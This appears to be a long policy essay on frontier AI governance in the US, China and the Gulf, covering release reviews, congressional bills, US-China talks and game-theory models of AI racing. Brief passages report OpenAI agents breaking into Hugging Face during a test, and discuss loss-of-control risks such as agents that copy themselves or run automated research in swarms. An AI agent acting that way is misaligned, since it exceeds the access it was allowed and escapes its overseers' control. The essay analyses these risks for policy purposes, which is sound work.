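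CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, among American states and abroad, that developers should publish safety plans. The computing threshold is a weaker part of the design. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers can stay below one by training more efficiently, and that later training can add new abilities with little extra computing power.

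At the federal level, Trump's order of 2 June ruled out turning its voluntary 30-day review into a compulsory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public couldn't use them for nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a full release.

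The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. A White House official disagreed, telling CNBC in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. But the same report cites two people who said officials were now choosing which companies could have early access.

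Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that no law authorised. The administration avoided this problem by using export controls, which Congress had already authorised for other purposes. The decision may still have been right. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and De Mooy thinks security reviews before release are reasonable in principle.

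They complain that nobody outside the government can check how officials use this power. By August about 100 organisations had early access, and officials had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy found no clear rule on when the 30 days begin, what happens when they end, or how a developer can appeal. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration finished its framework in early August but kept it secret, and still had not published it in mid-October. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could give one party's campaign staff early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's.

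Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework doesn't cover open models, including Chinese ones. An American company might therefore wait a month to release a model while its customers download a competing Chinese one.

In December the six companies that had signed Trump's September accord accepted its first deadlines. By the end of the month, each is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

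### Testing models like aircraft

Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. He wants the United States to treat frontier models as it treats aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for the government or for private organisations that it authorises and inspects. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block the release. To prevent political favouritism, it could do so only for those four dangers.

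The comparison with aircraft is useful but imperfect. Engineers have studied plane crashes for a century and know fairly well what to test, while researchers are still learning how to measure loss of control. AI systems can also do harm before they are released, whereas an aircraft can't hurt passengers until it flies. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

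Critics also doubt that Anthropic still wants rules this strong. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Some of this tension is hard to avoid, since any protection against an unfair president also gives a reckless company something to use in court. But Anthropic proposed the aviation model and has an obvious interest in the details, which is a good reason for Congress to write them itself.

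*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests | Power over release | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
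| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Each advanced model needs approval first | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions |

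The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the danger that Amodei described in September. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the government could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. However, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Amodei feared a disastrous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months. Only the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

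Whoever does the testing will need skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release gate's strength depends on the agency that runs it. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories to check, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state rules on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked senators to let states regulate more strictly than Congress and to have the government rather than the companies set binding standards. All three proposals will lapse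 in January unless Congress passes them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto whatever they pass.

### The Gulf's conflicts of interest

Gulf governments regulate AI mainly through data-protection laws, cybercrime laws and ethics guidelines. In Abu Dhabi, a council created in 2024 sets policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the council, G42 and MGX, and G42's chief executive is a council member. If G42 released an unsafe model, an order to withdraw it would cost the chairman's company money.

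Saudi Arabia combines the roles in a single agency, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which wrote the national strategy, runs major government data systems and enforces the personal data law. It also developed ALLaM, the Arabic model that Humain now offers. The authority reports to the prime minister, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who also chairs Humain. A Saudi who thought Humain had misused personal data would therefore complain to the agency that developed ALLaM.

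Defenders can argue that a ruler who owns the company has strong reason to protect its reputation, and that foreign partners impose their own standards. Microsoft invested in G42 only after the company accepted a binding agreement, backed by both governments, on security and responsible use. Dubai and Abu Dhabi also have financial free zones whose separate courts and data regulators give businesses there a more independent place to take disputes. But the Microsoft agreement gives ordinary residents no right to complain, and someone who criticises a state project online can be prosecuted under the cybercrime law.

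| | China | United States | Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main checks | Political content, training data, labels | Catastrophic risks under state laws, hacking ability in the federal review | Data protection and cybersecurity |
| When | Before public launch, then continuously | At release and after incidents, with federal review beforehand for some models | Mostly after a service is running |
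| Models used only inside a company | Not registered | Risk summaries to California | No separate frontier check |
| Who can object | Companies and users, through bodies the Party leads | Companies in court, and voters, journalists and whistleblowers | Mainly foreign partners and firms in the free zones |

### Why Chinese rules put speech first

The CAC already had censors, filtering software and working relationships with internet companies when chatbots arrived, so it could adapt a system it knew. Political content is also fairly easy to test, whereas checking whether a model could escape its developers' control requires scarce experts and has no agreed standard for passing. Censorship also interferes less with economic goals, because a chatbot that avoids discussing Taiwan can still help a factory meet its AI Plus target, while a long safety review would delay that.

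The security minister Chen Yixin's ranking of threats suggests that party leaders also have more to fear from speech in the short run. His essay, which *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) quotes at length, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos in a warning about automated hacking, so officials follow American frontier models closely. But he was concerned about what foreigners might do with them.

On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, noted that China still had no single national law on AI. The commission also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If the life cycle includes training and internal use, regulators could check models at the stage that registration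 now misses.

There are good reasons for caution. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024, then left it off the next one. The planning agency is also responsible for making AI Plus succeed, so it may care more about giving companies clear rules than about restraining them. The most important parts of the law will be those that determine whether officials must test models for loss of control and whether they can hold back a model that fails.

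### Who answers for the decisions?

State steering has already helped the Chinese government suppress dissent. In a 2023 study, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local protests with police purchases of facial-recognition systems. Unrest led officials to buy more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later protests. The companies that won the contracts later developed more commercial software. Surveillance and industrial policy therefore supported each other, so officials seem unlikely to give up one for the other.

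Defenders of the Chinese approach reply that a strong state protects people from powerful companies, and they have some evidence. China's privacy law restricts automated decisions and unfair differences in how companies treat customers, and its competition rules limit the power of dominant platforms. In 2021 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the facial data of a visitor who had sued. But ordinary citizens have no comparable way to make the police delete their facial data.

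American companies raise the opposite problem, because nobody elected their executives. Barkett argues that the executives' essays make this worse by leaving readers unable to imagine slower AI development or different leaders. If so, publishing more safety reports won't be enough, because the companies will still decide which futures are worth considering. Internal checks can also be weak. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

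Defenders of company power answer that customers can switch, employees can speak out and legislators can intervene. A private company can also refuse government demands, as Anthropic did over surveillance of Americans. That ability to refuse is a benefit of keeping companies separate from government, and the James Madison Institute fears that compulsory vetting would destroy it. An administration that controls when a company can start earning money from a model could demand safety information at first and political favours later.

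Tran offers a useful test for these replies, which is whether evidence of a mistake can reach someone with the authority to correct it and whether a practical alternative still exists. Both sides have weak points. A Chinese engineer can report a technical fault, but can't easily report a political one. An American hospital can choose its supplier, yet last summer Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models without warning. They had no say in the company's decision to build such dangerous models or in the government's decision to withdraw them.

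### Are open societies at a disadvantage?

Gardels argues that Western countries have no central institution able to control frontier AI. Scientists issue warnings, legislators respond slowly, and the public suspects that executives who call for regulation are trying to keep competitors out. The Chinese government, by contrast, has the authority to act and few doubts about using it.

He is right about legislation in Washington, where Congress has passed none of the main frontier bills. But the summer's events contradict his broader claim. The US government made a leading company's best models unavailable within two weeks of promising not to create a licensing system. It had no public law telling companies when this could happen again. California has binding rules on catastrophic risk, and the European Union has had binding duties for developers of the most capable models since August 2025.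 Chinese guidance on losing control of AI is still voluntary.

Gardels also observes that in China, aligning AI with people means aligning it with the Party. This weakens his case, because a government can be very good at stopping chatbots from criticising it and still be unprepared for an agent that copies itself onto other computers. Control over speech may even leave it less prepared. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, and officials lost valuable time against Covid-19. The leadership later imposed restrictions that few democracies could have matched, but only after it had heard and believed the bad news.

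Open societies are better placed to learn about problems with AI, but only if information about them is made public. Outsiders know a good deal about the Hugging Face break-in because an independent evaluator investigated it and published its findings. But De Mooy cites reports that the Trump administration told the government's own AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. If its reviews are secret, the US loses much of that advantage. It also doesn't gain the lasting authority that Gardels admires in Beijing, because a new president could abandon the reviews in a day.

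## What have rival governments agreed on so far?

Neither the United States nor China has accepted limits from the other on what its AI laboratories may build. They have agreed on smaller things since 2023, sometimes with dozens of other countries, but almost always through political statements that no court can enforce.

### From Bletchley to Lima

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories, which included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, promised to study the risks of the most capable models together and to write their own policies in response. The declaration did not require them to test models or restrain companies. Its main practical result was an international scientific report on advanced AI, led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, which first appeared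 in full in January 2025.

The governments that met in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to setting a limit. Twenty-seven countries and the EU promised to work out when the risks from a frontier model would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates signed, but China did not. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the hosts were more interested in investment, and governments agreed on no thresholds. China, India and the Emirates signed a general statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

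Sixteen companies made a firmer promise in Seoul. Each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and would not release a model whose risks it could not keep within the limits it had set. Abu Dhabi's G42 published its framework on time. China's Zhipu also signed but, like its main Chinese rivals, had published no such framework by the end of 2025. It faced no penalty because the promise was voluntary.

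American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a narrower discussion of security and risk.

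Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it the clearest understanding they have reached on military AI. It is only a statement, with no inspections to check it, and it covers only the decision to launch. An officer could make that decision in a few minutes on the advice of software that had wrongly detected an attack, without either government breaking its word. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts that a planned second round of talks never took place after Trump returned to office in 2025.

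### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the summit covered 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, but did not mention AI.

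American officials talked about AI in interviews instead. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Fudan analysts observe that this shifted the discussion from the two countries' own armed forces to terrorists and criminals, whom both governments fear.

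Bessent did not explain how such a protocol would deal with China's open-weight models, which criminals can download too. He also wanted to build "U.S. values" into AI rules and spread them worldwide, an aim that Beijing was unlikely to share. China's list of outcomes from the next summit did not include the protocol.

The new talks began in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade teams took over a subject that American security officials and diplomats had handled in Geneva. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to meet again on AI in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables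 and understandings* (2026) lists the AI talks seventh of the eight.

The United States and China did not agree on what to call the technology they had discussed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides would call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. In Xinhua's Chinese-language record of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence. Chinese officials seem willing to quote Trump's term but not to use it themselves.

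Neither government has published a definition of an incident. It is also unclear who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). If American agents broke into a Chinese company as they broke into Hugging Face, nothing published so far would clearly oblige Washington to report it. The leaders ended the summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), so the channel rests on two press statements.

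### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the year's third summit, where Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the speech, quotes him as expecting the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

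The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

In Xinhua's record, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate better, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The record presents these as Xi's own remarks, not a joint position, and does not mention military decisions. The joint decision it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

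Bessent may be right despite the omission, since both governments choose what to publish and the leaders may have wanted to keep a sensitive exchange private. But Beijing published the nuclear commitment from Lima, so it is willing to put this kind of understanding on record. Until it does the same for the military agreement in Shenzhen, that agreement is best treated as an American account of a conversation.

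Even in Bessent's account, the promise is unclear. He first applied it to "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, to "major" military actions and operations. Ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles would break the broader promise but might well be consistent with the narrower one. Human involvement could also mean planning an attack, or approving a thousand targets in an afternoon. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons suggests that American officials wanted to keep some freedom.

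Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### "Strategic stability"

In Beijing, both governments described their aim as a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" traditionally means a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* explains that people in Washington often use the term to mean reducing risk between rival powers, while Beijing gives it a much more political meaning. Foreign Minister Wang Yi linked it to competition within "proper limits", acceptance of China's path of development and respect for its "core interests". These include Taiwan, which Xi called the most important issue in the relationship. The White House fact sheet concentrated on trade and did not mention Taiwan.

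Liu sees Trump's apparent acceptance of this framework as the summit's most important result for Xi. But the US government had already adopted the phrase "strategic stability" in February, as the sociologist Junmin Wang notes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

The wording has since moved closer to China's. In May, the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, China's list of agreed outcomes had "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and in Shenzhen Xi said these three principles gave the phrase a new meaning. Wang Yi had already used the idea of respect to cover China's core interests, though an American negotiator might see the word as a courtesy.

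The two meanings cover different AI issues. In the American sense, an incident channel clearly contributes to strategic stability and chip export controls are a separate matter, but in the Chinese sense, new controls could violate it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The officials who write the action plan will have to decide whether to include such measures.

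### Larger groups in 2026

India hosted the next global summit in February 2026. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. They supported wider access to computing power, training and shared tools through voluntary schemes. Several large laboratories also promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. The language testing could help Hindi speakers whose chatbots keep misunderstanding them, but the promises are much less demanding than the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

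In 2024, the United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted both the American resolution, on safe AI, and the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. In August 2025, the Assembly agreed without a vote to create a panel of 40 experts to assess research and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can compare policies. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can make rules.

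The United States soon opposed even this. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July and the second for New York in 2027. In September, Trump rejected international oversight of AI in his speech to the Assembly.

China launched its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July. Chatham House counts 29 founding members, including South Africa, Senegal, Pakistan and Russia, and says a Chinese official told it privately that Beijing plans a vast expansion. At the launch, Xi offered training places and other aid, and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to make AI more secure. He did not propose that the organization inspect laboratories or stop releases. The founding members other than China have few frontier developers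 to inspect.

France chose a smaller group and included companies. On 9 November, six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American laboratories, have made promises that their own government has not. Google and Meta did not sign either.

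UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for much more on 23 November. He wants countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). His request is not binding, and the United States has already opposed a panel that can only publish research. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the one-year deadline.

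### Where the agreements cluster

| Subject | United States and China | Wider groups | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Human control of nuclear launches; by Bessent's account, human involvement in major operations | Declarations on responsible use, with fewer signatories in 2026 | A Chinese text on Shenzhen, and any way to check compliance |
| Misuse by third parties | Talks on non-state actors, a planned incident channel | Shared alerts under the Paris Call | A definition of an incident, rules for open-weight models |
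| Development aid | Support for each other's UN resolutions in 2024 | New Delhi declaration, World AI Cooperation Organization | Binding sums of money |
| Limits on frontier models | None | Seoul promise to define severe risks | Any agreed threshold |

Far more governments have signed agreements on development aid than on any other AI issue. American and Chinese leaders have said more to each other about human control, although the wider talks on military AI have lost support. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible military use, and the United States and China both declined.

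Preventing misuse is the newest area of agreement. According to Xinhua's record of the September talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the abuse of AI, which is close to what Bessent had said in May. But Xi did not limit this to terrorists and criminals, so a Chinese official could apply it to American cyberattacks, just as Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use.

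On frontier models, the two governments have agreed only to talk about testing, according to the American side. The only treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, requires countries that ratify it to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI, but lets them exempt national security. The United States signed it under Biden but has not ratified it, and China and the Gulf states have not signed.

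The Gulf states have kept good relations with both the United States and China. Besides signing the summit statements at Bletchley and Seoul, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates joined China in abstaining on a 2023 UN resolution about autonomous weapons, which the United States supported. In January 2026 the Emirates and Qatar joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI. The promises the Gulf states made in return for American chips are stricter, because Washington can enforce them by refusing the next licence, while no government faces a comparable penalty for ignoring what it signed at Bletchley or New Delhi.

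## Do different aims prevent cooperation?

Washington has much less hold over China than over the Gulf states, so any joint limit on frontier AI would need Beijing's consent.

Some Americans think the United States and China want AI for irreconcilable purposes. Andreessen, for example, wrote in a 2023 essay that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). If that were true, most agreements with Beijing would help a hostile government build tools of repression. Hine and Floridi's more careful comparison of official documents also traced obstacles to cooperation to each country's ideas about technology.

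Others blame conflicting interests, mistrust and the difficulty of checking promises, which could stop even two countries with the same aims from agreeing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled two countries with identical goals and information. The countries still raced whenever the expected gain from being first was large enough.

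A more hopeful argument is that different aims help cooperation, because a country that wants AI in its factories and a country that wants superintelligence are not competing for the same thing. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to this position. They argue that the United States has no urgent need to race to AGI if China isn't racing, and cite research from 2025 that found no good evidence that China was racing.

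### Restrain or race

These arguments can be tested with an example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race to superintelligence, without knowing what the other will do. Each country scores the possible outcomes by its own beliefs, and the order of the scores matters much more than their size.

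| What the country believes | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | It restrains alone | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first to superintelligence wins everything | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race, whatever the other does |
| The gains come mainly from diffusion | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Do what the other does |
| Uncontrolled superintelligence harms everyone | 3 | 0 | -1 | 0 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

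A country that expects the winner to take everything does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Two such countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could each get by holding back together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to represent the usual case for racing, after allowing for its dangers.

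If the gains come mainly from diffusion, racing alone is worth only 2, because the leader takes extra risks to reach a technology that others can soon adopt. A country now does better to restrain if its rival does too. But a country that restrains while its rival races still gets 0, so restraint requires some trust. If a country thinks its rival will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Restraint is better when *q* is above one half.

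*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this kind of problem a trust dilemma. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 and the other three values are the same as here, so the country needs to see only a one-in-nine chance that the other side will show restraint. Each side needs less trust in the other when both gain more from restraint.

A country that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to harm everyone doesn't need to trust its rival, because restraint is better for it whatever the rival does. Its payoff from restraint is 3 instead of 0 if the rival also holds back, and 0 instead of -1 if the rival races.

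Now suppose the United States believes that the winner takes everything and China believes that the gains come from diffusion. The United States races because racing gives it a higher payoff whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that the United States will race, so it must choose between getting 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It races too, and both countries get 1, as they would if both believed that the winner takes everything. China could not prevent this by assuring the United States that it only wants better factories, since an American government that believed it would still prefer the 4 from racing alone to the 3 from mutual restraint.

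If American leaders instead feared that superintelligence would harm everyone, they would show restraint. China could then safely do the same, and each country would get a payoff of 3 even though they still disagreed about what AI is likely to do. What the governments believe therefore matters more than whether they agree. Two governments in complete agreement will race if they both believe the winner takes everything. A country that fears superintelligence does worst when its rival believes this, because it shows restraint alone and gets 0.

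These results weaken the argument that different aims help, because different aims help only if neither country expects victory to be decisive. The example leaves out one benefit, since it doesn't include a choice between a slow race and a fast one. A country with no close rival could aim for superintelligence and still take its time over safety.

### What changes the numbers?

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the first country to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A careful country has a chance *x* of beating one that races, and each country that races causes both to lose *c*. Racing is always the better choice when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

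If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the countries race unless the shared danger is greater than 2. If the latecomer can adopt the new technology quickly, raising *B* to 8, the left side falls to 0.5, and a much smaller danger is enough to make mutual restraint stable. A country that bases its strategy on diffusion is in effect betting that *B* will be close to *A*.

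Whether countries cooperate also depends on the risk of catastrophe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares racing alone with a mutual pause worth 0. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, racing alone is also worth 0 when the risk is 10%, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Above 10%, each country would rather pause as long as the other does. If catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, the risk has to exceed 50% before they prefer to pause. One commenter objected that leaders may not calculate this way, since a person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a personal reason to take the risk.

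Fear also doesn't help much if a government expects its rival to go ahead anyway. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If these leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build superintelligence.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and allows for one country being ahead. If two equal rivals expect the winner to take everything and are fairly sure the technology will work, the paper's formulas make a joint pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Once catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad, each country should stop even if the other doesn't. When one country is far ahead, the leader may have good reason to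 pause while the other sees a chance to overtake, a possibility that American advocates of a pause have to take seriously.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more likely. Most of their evidence is from 2023 to 2025 and includes Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. Neither their model nor Abraham and colleagues' allows the two countries to hold different beliefs, though both groups recommend studying this.

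The small example also assumes that each government chooses once. Real governments can revise their policies every year and retaliate against a rival that cheats. A country that cheats then loses the benefits of later cooperation, which gives it a reason to keep its word. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI could end this repeated game, because a country that has already won everything needn't fear retaliation.

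They find that restraint lasts best when AGI is unlikely in any one period and slower development brings better returns in the meantime. A country that earns a lot from spreading existing AI therefore loses less by waiting. Warnings that powerful AI is very close could make leaders more afraid of disaster, but could also give them less reason to value promises about later years.

The example also leaves out companies. A government that cares mainly about diffusion can have laboratories in its country that want AGI, as China does with DeepSeek. It would have to control those laboratories before another government could rely on its promise. Roussel and colleagues add that American politicians face frequent elections, so a policy that serves the country over decades may not help the party in power.

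### Would the winner take everything?

The belief that one winner will take everything usually rests on the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate every rival. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to agree. In September 2026 he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

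IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow once a laboratory achieves recursive self-improvement. The leader can then interfere with its rivals' projects, expand its industry and invent new kinds of weapons before anyone catches up.

Carnegie's Matt Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma but doubts the decisive advantage. He told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, two analysts of nuclear deterrence explain some of the reasons. No country can rehearse a first strike on the real target, so its leaders could never be nearly certain that it would work. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Hackers might have more success against the networks that connect leaders to their weapons, but nobody could test that attack in advance either.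 China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads, so a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave about 30.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the size of the lead matters. An AI system at level 30 might defeat a country whose best system is at level 15, but not one whose best is at level 29. Big leads are also hard to keep, because spies can steal a model's weights and competitors can train their own models on its answers. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using this second method, known as distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. If the agencies were right, the distillation is evidence that American leads don't last long.

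A sudden acceleration in AI research could still take the leader from level 29 to level 45 before its rivals responded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result. Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on how well developers can supervise automated research, which nobody yet knows.

They therefore reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer always the best choice. The reduction is too small to support that conclusion. At 3, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Doubts about decisive advantage change the best choice only if they make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint.

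Katzke and Futerman have a different objection, which holds even if the decisive advantage is real. A Chinese government that believed in it would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could copy the work, the American lead would disappear. If they couldn't, China would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Convincing Beijing that the advantage is decisive would bring the two countries' beliefs closer together but make war more likely.

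### Slowing down or holding China back?

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for a slower pace, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked the US government to keep restricting chip sales to China. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded more mildly, criticising "confrontation and vicious competition" and asking all sides to develop AI together, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

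Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gave ABC News a more precise version of the Chinese objection. She asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power. Each country, she said, wants to stop the other from controlling technology it needs. That conflict would exist even if both governments wanted AI for the same purposes.

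American officials give Beijing further reason for suspicion. In June Bessent said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins".

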